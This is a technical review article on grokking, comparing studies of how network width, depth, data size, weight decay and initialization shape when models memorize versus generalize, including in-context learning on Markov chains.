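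The training settings may account for another part of the gap. Song and Ye used a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest Kataria tested, and a weight decay of 1.0, the second highest. According to the combined terms in Kataria's extended fit, a low learning rate and a strong weight decay both make width more helpful. Architecture could matter too, but neither study trained the two kinds of network side by side.

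The difference in computation follows from the exponents. If computation per epoch is proportional to parameter count, total computation stays the same when doubling the parameters halves the number of epochs, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Song and Ye's exponent of 1.11 is slightly above this, and Kataria's result is far below it. Widening Song and Ye's transformer from 40 to 80 at modulus 113 multiplies the parameter count by 3.7 and cuts generalization time 4.2-fold, so total computation falls by about 13%.

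Neither exponent describes the delay. As Song and Ye's transformers grow past the onset, they generalize in fewer epochs, but the delay increases from zero because they begin to fit the training half first. Kataria recorded the delay in every successful run and found that stronger weight decay shortened it by more than a factor of ten, but did not fit a formula for how it changes with width. Some of Kataria's networks generalized with almost no delay, although even the narrowest had about as many parameters as the transformers in which Song and Ye saw delays at modulus 97. The weak effect of width on generalization time that Kataria found is therefore compatible with a strong effect of size on where the delay begins.

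## Experiments: how the data needed to generalize change with model size

Song and Ye credit two earlier studies with showing that training changes as models and datasets grow. Davies and colleagues varied only the size of the network. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied both network size and the amount of data, and concluded that larger networks need fewer examples to generalize. But Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, reported that among small language models, larger ones need more examples.

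### Grokking along the size axis

Davies and colleagues describe training as the gradual learning of several patterns, which are separate ways of getting answers right. At time *t*, pattern *i* gives the right answer on a training example with probability

*pᵢ*(*t*) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(*t* − *bᵢ*))),

an S-shaped curve with height γᵢ, steepness αᵢ and midpoint *bᵢ*. The network gets a training example right if any pattern does. Each pattern also has a fixed score for how well it works on new examples.

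Three patterns are enough to produce grokking: a heuristic that is learned quickly and generalizes, a memorizing pattern that is learned somewhat more slowly and doesn't generalize, and a pattern that is learned slowly and generalizes. Changing only the heights of the first and last patterns turns the grokking curve into double descent. Modular division has such a heuristic, because zero divided by anything is zero. The network learned this rule, which covers 96 entries of the table, early in training, and its test accuracy briefly rose above chance. Memorization then pushed its accuracy on the other held-out entries below chance.

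The model also depends on the assumption that training favors the slow pattern. If the network relied equally on memorization and the rule when both answer every training example correctly, its test accuracy would stop at 50%, because memorization scores zero on new examples. Since this preference is assumed, the model describes the switch to the rule but doesn't explain it.

Davies and colleagues proposed that enlarging a network acts like training it for longer. To test this, they trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the width where the networks began to fit the training data, and then fell again. They call this pattern model-wise grokking.

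One critic objected that larger models are already known to learn faster and generalize better after the same number of steps, which would explain the result. One author agreed that larger models tend to do this and replied that nothing in the paper contradicts it. The critic also complained that "different patterns are learned at different speeds" only restates the observation. The author defended the phrase as a way to describe grokking and double descent together.

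Because every network trained for the same number of steps, the first objection is hard to rule out. If all networks go through the same stages but wider ones reach them sooner, then at step 400,000 the narrow networks will still be at an early stage, the middle ones will have memorized and the widest will have generalized. Weight decay was also so weak that, at the learning rate and penalty used, it would shrink the weights by only about 0.4% over the whole run, so some networks that had only memorized by the end might have generalized later. The experiment shows that size changes what a network has learned by a given step, but it doesn't show how much data each width needs.

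### Two boundaries on one map

Huang and colleagues started from the critical dataset size described in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Above this size, the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing one. They trained one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 64 on addition modulo 113, using 2,000 to 4,000 of the 12,769 possible examples and 11 random seeds for each combination of width and dataset size. Every network soon fitted its training data. At width 64, 3,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on new ones, while at width 32 the network needed 4,000. Huang and colleagues state that the critical dataset size decreases as model size increases.

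The threshold is gradual. At width 64, final accuracy improved between 2,000 and 3,000 examples, and the improvement was spread over about 1,000 examples for every network. The amount of data needed differed by as much between the narrowest and widest networks, so the exact size of the effect depends on the accuracy chosen as the cutoff.

The second boundary is the number of examples a network can memorize. To measure it, Huang and colleagues gave the whole addition table random labels and recorded the accuracy each network reached. They assigned *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* the same label, because addition has this symmetry and a network can use it to store less. That leaves 6,441 independent labels. As expected, wider networks memorized more.

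One boundary falls with model size and the other rises, so they cross. Together they divide the map into four regimes:

| Regime | Where it occurs | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More data than the network can memorize | Width 8, 3,000 examples | It memorizes part of the data, then improves on training and new examples together |
| Ungrokking | The network can memorize everything, and the data are below the critical size | Width 32, 2,600 examples | It memorizes and fails on new examples |
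| Semi-grokking | The data are close to the critical size | Width 32, 3,000 examples | It memorizes, then becomes partly accurate on new examples |
| Grokking | The network can memorize everything, and the data are above the critical size | Width 64, 3,000 examples | It memorizes, then becomes nearly perfect on new examples |

Progression and grokking both involve a late improvement on new examples, but the weight norm typically rises during the improvement in progression and falls in grokking. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to the remaining training error, which pushes a network that can't memorize all its data towards the rule. They attribute the fall to weight decay, which favors the circuit with the smaller weight norm when little training error remains. Progression was also less reliable, and only some of the five runs at width 8 clearly showed it.

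### Testing the map

Enlarging a network on a fixed dataset traces a straight line across the map. With few examples, the line passes through the ungrokking region, so accuracy on new examples should rise, fall and rise again. With more examples, the line stays above that region and accuracy should keep rising.

Huang and colleagues found this pattern in networks with widths from 4 to 100. With 2,600 training examples, accuracy on new examples dropped to zero at widths from 24 to 40. With 3,000, it dipped less, between widths 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it didn't dip.

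They also predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical dataset size and deepen the dip, and tested this with (*a* + *b*)² modulo 113. With 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which had not happened for plain addition. However, squaring also reduces the number of possible answers from 113 to 57, which lowers the information in each label from about 6.8 bits to 5.8. Labels with less information take less capacity to memorize, which would also raise the critical size, so the experiment doesn't show that the harder rule caused the change.

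The map is based on the assumption that a network able to memorize its training data will do so before it generalizes. Song and Ye later found networks with ample capacity that generalized without a delay, so the capacity boundary shows only where a network becomes able to memorize before generalizing. Their formulas also predict a dataset size above which no network consistently groks, whereas on the map a large enough network can grok at any dataset size above the crossing.

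Huang and colleagues also trained networks on 3,000 addition examples mixed with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random labels. These networks failed on held-out additions until they were about 1,570 times larger than networks trained on addition alone. They suggest that a network first needs enough capacity to memorize the random labels, with parameters left over to learn the addition rule.

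Interference between the two tasks is a more likely explanation for so large an effect than a shortage of storage. Doubling the number of random labels hardly changed the size at which networks succeeded. If the comparison is with the width-64 network, which has roughly 64,000 parameters, the successful networks had about 100 million. Even at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, that is enough to store all the labels more than a thousand times. But when Huang and colleagues reduced interference by giving each task its own part of the feedforward layer, networks learned addition at much smaller sizes.

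### Language models that seem to need more data as they grow

Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Ordinary training on this task shows no clear grokking, so they slowed generalization by multiplying the standard initial weights by 10, using a weak weight decay of 0.01 and switching off dropout. A one-layer network of width 128 fitted its training reviews, but its accuracy on new ones stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until about 350,000 steps. It then jumped to about 87%.

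Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest number of training examples at which a network reaches a chosen test accuracy. To see how it changes with model size, they varied the width from 16 to 256 and trained on between 10% and 100% of the 21,072 training reviews. As width increased, the network fell short of 80% accuracy on more of these datasets, and its average accuracy across all of them fell. Networks with more layers also needed more data. They conclude that the critical data size increases with model size.

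The trend was not uniform. The highest accuracies came from wider networks trained on most of the data, and Zhu and colleagues call the changes with width minor because the range of sizes was small. They compare the result to inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task. They tentatively suggest that a single language task becomes unusually hard under these training settings, and that the larger datasets and stronger regularization of ordinary language models hide the effect.

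### Why the two studies disagree

Every network in the experiment probably had room to memorize the whole training set, so limited storage can't explain why the larger language models did worse. The models' vocabulary had about 30,000 tokens, so even at width 16 the embedding table alone contained about 480,000 parameters. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the table could store the 21,072 positive-or-negative labels about 18 times over.

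The papers' different definitions of the critical point are not enough to explain their opposite trends either. Huang and colleagues define it as the dataset size at which two circuits are equally efficient, and Zhu and colleagues define it by a target accuracy, but both measure it by accuracy on held-out examples at the end of training.

The choice of target accuracy could still exaggerate the effect on reviews, where accuracy changes slowly with the amount of data. Zhu and colleagues found that cutting a training set of Yelp reviews to a tenth of its size lowered performance by only about 5%. Suppose a narrow network scores 79%, 80% and 81% with 40%, 50% and 60% of the data, and a wide one scores one point lower each time. The wide network would need a fifth more data to reach 80%, so a small difference in accuracy could produce a large difference in critical data size. However, the choice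 of target doesn't explain why the wide network would be less accurate in the first place.

Addition modulo 113, a task that both studies used, provides a better clue. Zhu and colleagues also trained a one-layer network of width 128 on this task, with a weight decay of 1 and without enlarging the initial weights. The network generalized from about 2,000 examples, fewer than Huang and colleagues needed at width 64. This result covers only one width and comes from a separate set of experiments, but it continues the downward trend Huang and colleagues found.

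Kataria's exponents for width, *H*, and for the share of the table used for training, *D*, point the same way. Holding generalization time constant gives

*D* ∝ *H*^(−0.27/2.04) ≈ *H*^(−0.13).

Doubling the width therefore cuts the data needed to generalize within a given number of steps by about 9%. Huang and colleagues found a 25% reduction between widths 32 and 64. The networks were different, but there is reasonable evidence that wider networks need less data to generalize on modular arithmetic.

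The reversal on reviews could come from the task. Addition has one compact rule that covers every case, whereas judging a review depends on many partial clues, and extra width may make it easier to fit accidental ones. This explanation is conjecture, because neither study varied model size on both kinds of task under the same settings, and Zhu and colleagues changed the initial weights and weight decay along with the task.

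### Initial weights, weight decay and training time

Zhu and colleagues have direct evidence that their settings delay generalization. Larger initial weights slowed convergence, and stronger weight decay sped it up. They estimate the generalization time as

*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀/*w**) / γ,

where *w*₀ is the initial weight norm, *w** is the norm at which the network generalizes and γ is the rate of decay. At their learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01, γ is about 0.00001 per step. Undoing the tenfold increase in the initial weights would then take about 230,000 steps, the same order as the 350,000 steps before the jump in accuracy.

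It is less certain that these settings explain the effect of size. Larger initial outputs and greater width can each prolong lazy training, so together they might hinder the widest networks most. Repeating the width comparison with ordinary initial weights would test this. If the widest networks no longer needed the most data, initialization would be the likely cause.

Weight norm may also be too simple a guide, since the network that Kumar and colleagues trained grokked while its norm increased. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) cites a similar result by Golechha, whose networks grokked even when a reversed penalty pushed their weights to grow.

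Training length matters especially when weight decay is weak. In Kataria's experiments, nearly all configurations generalized within 150,000 steps when weight decay was 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Zhu and colleagues used 0.01. If their wider networks generalized more slowly, stopping all runs at the same step would make those networks appear to need more data. Extending the runs that had not generalized would show whether they needed more examples or only more time.

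The same doubt applies to Huang and colleagues' results. A wider network that learns faster can generalize from fewer examples before training stops, even if a narrower one could do the same with more training. They attribute the drop in data needed to circuit efficiency, but did not measure how large each circuit's weights had to be at different widths. Their results show that wider networks needed less data under their training schedule, but not how much of that reduction would remain with unlimited training.

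## Experiments: depth

Zhu and colleagues found that small language models needed more data to generalize when they were deeper or wider. Extra layers add parameters, as extra width does, but they also change which rules a given number of units can express, how gradients reach the early layers and how stable training is. Any of these could be the reason when a deeper network generalizes later or never.

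### What an extra layer changes

Each layer works on the results of the layer before it, so a deep network can build a rule in stages. To check whether eight binary digits contain an odd number of ones, it can compare the digits in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and finally the last two. A network with one hidden layer has to handle all eight digits at once.

The gradient also has to reach every layer during training. For the first layer, it is a product with one factor for each later layer. If every layer shrinks the gradient by 20%, about 17% of it remains after eight layers and about 1% after twenty. If the layers enlarge it instead, training can become unstable. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a path around the layer. Layer normalization also helps by rescaling each layer's values to a standard size.

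Depth can affect training even in a stack of linear layers, which computes only what a single linear layer can. Suppose the stack represents a positive weight *w* as a product *uv*, with *u* = *v*. If gradient descent would change a single weight at rate *g*, it changes the product at rate 2*wg*, so a weight of 0.01 grows a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1. Training therefore tends to produce solutions with a few large weights.

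Depth helps if the rule needs only a few weights. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) found that shallow linear models needed an explicit penalty to learn such a rule, while deeper ones could learn it without one. Adding depth could therefore produce or remove grokking without changing what the model can compute.

### Plain and residual networks on modular addition

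In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa trained networks without attention on 20% of the possible additions modulo 97, with five random seeds per configuration and up to 400,000 steps. The first three rows of the table compare depths, and the last row comes from a later experiment in the same paper. The parameter counts are calculated from the paper's description of the layers.

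| Layers | Type and width | Parameters | Runs that fitted the training data | Runs that generalized | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain, 256 | 180,000 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 |
| 4 | Plain, 256 | 310,000 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | Residual, 512 | At least 2 million | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 33,000 |
| 4 | Plain, 512, new training settings | 1.15 million | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 46,000 |

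None of the four-layer networks reached 99% training accuracy, so they never fully memorized the training data. This counts against Manir and Rupa's suggestion that these networks failed because the memorizing solution was too entrenched to escape. Later in the paper, Manir and Rupa themselves attribute the failure under these settings to weight decay strong enough to prevent memorization.

They also conclude that deeper networks need residual connections and layer normalization to grok. The last row of the table contradicts this for four layers. All five plain networks generalized with a quarter of the weight decay, three times the learning rate and twice the width. In a separate sweep at this width, a weight decay of 0.001 gave the shortest delays, but doubling it to 0.002 prevented the networks from fitting the training data within 60,000 steps.

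Depth still mattered, because two-layer networks fitted the data under the settings where four-layer ones failed to. One plausible reason is that weight decay shrinks every layer and the output depends on the product of the layers. If weight decay holds each layer to 70% of the required size, the output reaches 49% of its target size with two layers but 24% with four. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, also mattered. When Manir and Rupa replaced the smooth function GELU under the original settings, two of the five four-layer networks generalized with ReLU and three with tanh.

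Memorization won in three other runs. One two-layer network and two eight-layer networks fitted the training data by step 2,000 but did not generalize in the remaining 398,000 steps.

The eight-layer result does not isolate the effect of residual connections. These networks were also twice as wide as the two-layer ones, had more than ten times as many parameters, and used layer normalization and a cap on gradient size. Manir and Rupa trained no plain eight-layer network and no residual two-layer network for comparison. Five seeds are also too few to compare success rates, since three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The mean delays are equally unreliable, because one two-layer run took 210,000 steps while the other three averaged 26,000, which is faster than the eight-layer networks.

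### How tuning changed the gap between architectures

The same paper shows how much a comparison can depend on tuning. Manir and Rupa first estimated that a transformer's delay was 2.18 times a plain network's. With revised settings the ratio fell to 1.11, the figure in their abstract. When they tuned weight decay separately for each architecture, it rose to 1.90, which they call their definitive comparison. About three quarters of the transformer's extra delay in the first estimate therefore remained after separate tuning.

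The paper attributes the low ratio of 1.11 to weight decay that was too weak in the transformer. However, a poorly tuned transformer would make the gap look larger, and the transformer's mean delay was 50,800 steps both before and after tuning. The ratio rose because the plain network's delay fell from 45,600 to 26,800 steps. The remaining gap is uncertain because the tuned transformer's delays had a standard deviation of nearly 39,000 steps across five seeds.

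Using the same weight decay for every architecture would not have made the comparison fair either, because the value at which grokking begins depends on the architecture. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that grokking begins at a weight decay of 0.0077 in a small transformer and 0.0511 in a four-layer plain network. Weight decay may need to be tuned separately for each depth for the same reason.

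### Deeper networks on handwritten digits

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) found more grokking in deeper networks in an early study, *Deep Grokking*. They trained plain networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, each 400 units wide, on images of handwritten digits. To produce grokking, they multiplied the standard initial weights by 8 and used a weak weight decay of 0.01.

With 5,000 training images, deeper networks took longer both to fit the training images and to classify new ones. With 7,000, the four-layer network generalized without a clear delay, but test accuracy in the deeper networks rose in two steps, the second after the network had fitted the training images. Both rises came later in the 12-layer network than in the 8-layer one, and the first stopped at a much lower accuracy.

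Fan and colleagues linked these rises to the rank of the internal features, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary across images. When test accuracy rose only once, rank started to fall at about the same time. When accuracy rose twice, rank fell early in training, increased during the first rise and fell again during the second. The weight norm was a poor indicator of generalization, because it declined along nearly the same smooth curve in runs that generalized very differently.

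They also counted the layers with a rank below 300. After training on 5,000 images, the 4-layer network had one such layer, the 8-layer network had three and the 12-layer network had six. They suggest that a long stretch of these compressing layers makes grokking more pronounced. Like greater depth, raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.05 produced the two-step pattern when they trained on 2,000 or 5,000 images.

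Fan and colleagues observed a correlation with rank but did not change rank directly. Notsawo and colleagues later provided more direct evidence by training a network on modular addition with a penalty that favors low-rank weights. The network grokked, and a stronger penalty shortened the delay before it generalized. They also found that without weight decay, the weight norm could grow while the network generalized.

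Manir and Rupa, by contrast, found that five networks of width 512 grokked at similar weight norms, averaging 0.022 per parameter, while a two-layer network of width 256 grokked at 0.070. They attribute the difference to width, but the plain networks in the comparison also differed in depth, and they ran each configuration only once.

### Whether the digit networks started equal

The parameter count in Fan and colleagues' experiment roughly tripled with depth, from about 640,000 to 1.9 million. Storage capacity is unlikely to explain the results, because the labels of 5,000 digits contain only about 17,000 bits, probably far less than even the smallest network could store.

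Initialization is a more serious problem. Fan and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 8 at every depth, but the effect compounds from layer to layer. With the default initialization in PyTorch, the software they used, each ReLU layer shrinks a typical signal to about 41% of its size. Multiplying the weights by 8 makes the signal grow roughly 3.3-fold per layer instead. Ignoring biases, it grows about a hundredfold over 4 layers and more than a millionfold over 12.

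Larger initial outputs make training lazier, as in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. This may be why the deeper networks generalized later. Giving each depth its own multiplier, so that all the networks started with outputs of the same size, would test this explanation.

The deeper networks also took longer to fit the training images, so slower training overall may partly explain why their test accuracy rose later. Fan and colleagues did not tune the learning rate or weight decay separately for each depth.

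### When a deep network memorizes

*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) gives a clearer case of memorization winning. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, to reproduce their input. They used a single training image, of the digit 7, and no weight decay. All the networks could represent the copying rule, and all learned to reproduce the 7.

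Networks with up to five layers also copied new images fairly accurately. A 20-layer network produced the 7 whatever image it received. Giving it about ten times as many channels, the convolutional equivalent of extra width, did not help, so the failure did not come from a shortage of parameters.

A deep network can still learn the copying rule. Zhang and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on 60,000 digits, and it learned to copy even images that were not digits. A network of the same depth trained on only one example learned the memorizing solution.

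Poor signal flow may still have favored memorization. In an untrained 20-layer network, the outputs of layers beyond the sixth were useless to a simple digit classifier. A network that has lost most of the information about its input can still learn to produce one fixed image. So although fitting the training set rules out a complete failure of optimization, difficulty in training can still influence which solution the network learns.

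Zhang and colleagues saw the same shift toward a constant output in deep linear networks. This fits the preference for simple weights that Notsawo and colleagues describe. A linear network needs a full-rank map to copy any image, but only a rank-one map to turn every input into a multiple of the same image. On this interpretation, depth helps when the rule has low rank and hurts when it has high rank, but neither paper tests this directly.

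### Depth at a fixed parameter count

Song and Ye varied depth to test whether the point where memorization becomes faster than generalization still predicts where grokking begins. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on division at five primes, with four seeds and target sizes from 5,000 to 500,000 parameters. At each target size, they kept parameter counts roughly equal across depths.

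Of the 25 combinations of prime and depth, 16 had no measured crossing and 23 had no identifiable onset. Only two combinations had both. Grokking began about 27% below the crossing in the two-layer model and 43% below it in the six-layer model. Song and Ye call the depth results inconclusive and did not calculate a correlation.

Holding the parameter count equal also makes deeper networks narrower. At modulus 113, a two-layer network with 200,000 parameters is about 75 units wide, and a ten-layer one is about 35. With 5,000 parameters, the ten-layer network is about five units wide. Song and Ye used the same learning rate, weight decay and limit of 5,000 epochs at every depth. The missing results could therefore come from depth, narrowness or training settings that suit shallow networks better.

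In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) compared language models of different depths at a larger scale, with total parameters fixed at 41, 134 or 374 million. To keep the total fixed as they added layers, they narrowed the feedforward blocks and left the width of the attention layers unchanged. Starting from the usual proportions, doubling the number of layers cuts the feedforward width to a quarter. Language modeling got worse once the feedforward blocks became narrower than their input vectors, which limited how many layers they could add before the narrowing hurt performance.

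Petty and colleagues then trained these models further on tasks that require combining familiar words and structures in new ways. Deeper models generally did better, but most of the gain came from adding the first few layers. Deeper models kept their advantage when this training started from checkpoints with equal language-modeling performance, so better language modeling does not fully explain it. The researchers measured accuracy on new combinations but did not test whether generalization came later than memorization.

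### An experiment to separate depth from parameter count

An experiment on grokking could combine these controls in a grid of depths and parameter counts. Every network in the grid, including the shallowest, would have residual connections and layer normalization. Comparing them with plain networks of the same depths and sizes would show what these additions contribute.

1. At each depth, researchers would set the initial weights so that the networks start with outputs of similar size and their features move at similar rates.
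2. They would tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for every combination of depth and size, with the same number of trials for each, and then run the final comparison on new seeds.
3. They would train each network on both random labels and the real task.
4. They would record when each run fits the training data and when it generalizes, and give runs that have only memorized much more time.

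If a network fits neither the real training data nor random labels that should be within its capacity, optimization has probably failed. If it fits the real training data but stays at chance on new examples, it has memorized the data without generalizing within the training budget. If generalization times at different depths fall on the same curve when plotted against parameter count, depth has no separate effect on generalization time. If deeper networks generalize later than shallower ones with the same parameter count, comparing their memorization times would show whether they learn everything more slowly or only the rule.

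At the smallest sizes, narrow layers would still confound the effect of depth, so the comparison should use parameter counts large enough for the deepest network to fit random labels easily. It would also need many more seeds, because reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 runs per configuration.

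## Experiments: transformers that learn in context before or instead of memorizing

In most of the experiments on modular arithmetic, a network memorizes first and generalizes later, if at all. Transformers that learn to predict from context can reverse this order. They first learn a method that works on new tasks, and with further training they replace it with one that works only on tasks they have memorized. Model size can then affect both whether the generalizing method forms and how long it lasts.

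### Predicting the next state of a chain

A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. With ten states, a 10 × 10 table of probabilities describes the whole chain, and 90 of its 100 numbers are free because each row must sum to 1. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task in which a transformer reads a sequence from one of *K* random chains and predicts each next state. The *K* tables stay the same throughout training but the sequences are always new, so the network can memorize the chains but not the sequences.

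Gibson and colleagues used this task to study how a two-layer transformer with a width of 64 switches between memorizing and generalizing. The generalizing solution counts transitions in the context. If state 7 followed 12 of the last 20 appearances of state 3, the network predicts state 7 with a probability of about 60% the next time state 3 appears. This works for any chain. The memorizing solution uses the context only to identify which of the *K* chains produced it. It then predicts from a table stored in the network's weights, which doesn't help with chains outside the training set.

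Memorizing gives better predictions on the training chains because identifying one of 94 chains takes only about 6.6 bits of evidence, whereas counting requires a sequence long enough to estimate 90 probabilities. Training therefore favors memorization in the long run if the network can store the chains.

Both solutions have a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs and ignores the order. The network learns crude counting first. With few chains in the training set, it next switches to crude memorization, then gradually to full memorization. With many chains, it jumps from crude to full counting.

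### The counting circuit and the memorizing circuit

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by disabling the connections between parts of the network one at a time and measuring how much its predictions changed. Full counting relies on an induction head, a circuit that spans two attention layers. The first layer copies each state into the position after it. The second layer finds the positions that hold a copy of the current state and averages the states at those positions, which gives the frequency of each possible next state.

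The memorizing circuit turns each pair of neighboring states into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the sequence. The last feedforward block decodes the average into a prediction. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector because it identifies the chain. When they replaced the task vector of a sequence from chain A with one from chain B, the network predicted according to B's table.

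Park and colleagues also found evidence of stored tables in the feedforward blocks. After a network had gone back to memorizing, some of its units encoded the transition probabilities of particular training chains. The researchers found no such units while the network was generalizing.

### The lower threshold depends on speed

Gibson and colleagues found that the transformer formed an induction head only when the training set had more than about 94 chains, a threshold they call *K*₁*. With fewer chains, it went straight from crude counting to memorization. The change at the threshold is abrupt. When they trained 64 networks with different random seeds on 94 chains, each one either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

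Speed is the better explanation for such a low threshold. Above the threshold, the induction head forms in about the same number of steps for any number of chains, while memorization slows down as the number grows. Limited storage can't explain a threshold this low, because the same network memorizes larger sets of chains if training continues.

A simple model shows why the outcome is so abrupt. Gibson and colleagues treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two circuits' predictions:

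*π* = *θ* × *π*(generalizing) + (1 − *θ*) × *π*(memorizing).

Training shifts the weight *θ* towards the circuit that currently predicts better. Each circuit's gradient is proportional to its weight, so a circuit whose weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 learns about a fifth as fast. If the weights change faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide which circuit the model ends up relying on, even when the slower circuit would eventually have predicted better. In Nguyen and Reddy's rate equations, by contrast, the leading circuit slows the other by reducing the error they share.

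Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit formed. To slow the induction head, they reduced the gradient for attention to the previous state. The threshold roughly doubled, although the network's size, architecture and storage capacity stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the speed of learning sets the threshold.

In their other test, they fed the identity of the current chain into a feedforward block, which raised the threshold about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret because the network also no longer had to work out which chain it was reading.

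They also analysed how long the induction head takes to form, using a simplified network with only attention layers and eight parameters besides its positional weights. At first this network attends evenly to the whole sequence, and two weak correlations in the data slowly move it towards the induction head. Their effect weakens as sequences get longer, so the formation time grows roughly as *N*/log *N*, where *N* is the sequence length. Doubling the length from 256 to 512 would increase the formation time by a factor of about 1.8. A modified two-layer transformer followed the same relation. The theory doesn't cover more sophisticated optimizers, and it doesn't predict the effect of model size because the simplified network has no width to vary.

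### The upper threshold probably depends on storage

With somewhat more than 94 chains, the transformer generalizes for a while and then memorizes. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until training loss fell below the best value that counting can reach, which is impossible without some memorization. This time increased steeply with the number of chains, roughly as

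Δ*τ* ∝ (*K*₂* − *K*)^(−2), with *K*₂* ≈ 7,000.

If we ignore an extra linear term in the fit, the predicted period of generalization is 4 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. At 7,000 chains it becomes infinite, so above this second threshold the network should keep the generalizing solution however long training continues.

The value of 7,000 is an extrapolation. The threshold is hard to observe directly because a network that still generalizes at the end of a run might memorize later. Gibson and colleagues also measured what fraction of the chains each network memorized. This fraction began to fall at about 256 chains, and a straight line through the data reaches zero at about 5,000. Both estimates come from four random seeds per setting. They place the limit at several thousand chains but differ on its exact value.

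To study what causes this limit, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that contains only the memorizing circuit and is too simple to form an induction head. One feedforward block encodes pairs of neighboring states, the model averages these encodings into a task vector, and another feedforward block decodes that vector. The model reaches its limit at the number of chains where it no longer predicts the training chains better than counting does.

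The limit grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, as long as the vector had fewer than 100 numbers, which is the size of a full table. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the limit tenfold, while adding a hidden layer to the encoder hardly changed it. This suggests that the limit comes from retrieving the right table from the weights rather than from identifying the chain.

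These size effects come from the reduced model. In the full transformer, Gibson and colleagues measured both thresholds at a width of 64, so the evidence that storage causes the upper threshold is less direct than the evidence that speed causes the lower one.

The reduced model could also generalize without an induction head. When the task vector had at least 100 numbers and the training data included enough chains, the decoder learned to read transition probabilities from the vector, which works for any chain. With few chains, it memorized them even when the vector had room for a full table of transition probabilities. Extra width may therefore give a transformer a second way to generalize, but only if the training data are diverse.

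### What the two thresholds imply for size

In the full transformer, the task vector can't have more dimensions than the network's width. Widening the network, or making its feedforward decoder more expressive, should therefore raise the upper threshold. The lower threshold could move either way, depending on which circuit speeds up more, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

The table compares the measured network with an imaginary larger one whose thresholds are 300 and 70,000 chains.

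| Chains in training | Measured network (94 and 7,000) | Imaginary larger network (300 and 70,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Never generalizes | Never generalizes |
| 150 | Generalizes temporarily | Never generalizes |
| 3,000 | Generalizes temporarily | Generalizes temporarily |
| 20,000 | Keeps generalizing | Generalizes temporarily |
| 100,000 | Keeps generalizing | Keeps generalizing |

The larger network memorizes 150 chains too quickly for an induction head to form, but with 20,000 chains it generalizes first and has enough capacity to memorize later. If it formed its induction head much sooner, its lower threshold might fall to 40, and it would generalize for a while even with 50 chains.

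Researchers often test every network at the end of a fixed training run and look for the number of tasks above which it generalizes. That number lies somewhere between the two thresholds and depends on when training stops. Park and colleagues, for example, saw in-context learning fade mainly when they trained on up to about 1,000 chains, but the extrapolation by Gibson and colleagues suggests that with longer training it would also fade with several thousand. A larger network could therefore appear to need more diverse data just because it reaches the memorizing stage sooner.

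### Width on the same task

The most direct evidence about the lower threshold comes from Park and colleagues, who increased the width of their two-layer transformer from 64 to 256. The number of chains needed for full counting to appear rose 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024. They looked for counting at every stage of training, so they could not have missed a network that generalized first and memorized later. Because a wider network should still be able to implement the counting method, they conclude that extra width speeds up memorization more than counting on this task. This agrees with the two-threshold account.

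All widths used the same total computation. The wider network had about 16 times as many parameters, so it trained for about a sixteenth as many steps. Having fewer steps probably doesn't explain the result, though, because the wide network had enough time to learn counting with 1,024 chains, and the induction head should take about as long to form with fewer chains if nothing interferes.

With equal computation, smaller networks learned the counting method more reliably, and there was no apparent minimum size for learning in context. When all the networks instead trained for 10,000 steps, larger ones generalized better, and there seemed to be a minimum size. Park and colleagues now reject that conclusion because larger networks make more progress per step, so the small ones may simply have needed more training. They argue that a study by Kirsch and colleagues (2022), which reported that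 larger transformers were better at learning in context, has the same problem.

Comparing networks at equal computation is useful for deciding how to use a fixed training budget, but it doesn't show what each network would do with unlimited training. To locate the two thresholds, researchers would have to train each network until it either forms an induction head or memorizes, and then keep training to see whether generalization lasts.

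Park and colleagues also made memorization easier by reducing the number of states from ten to two. Counting was then almost never the dominant strategy, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so memorizing 2,048 of them means storing 4,096 numbers, fewer than the 5,760 for 64 ten-state chains. The network therefore had less to memorize, which fits both an explanation based on how fast it memorizes and one based on how much it can store.

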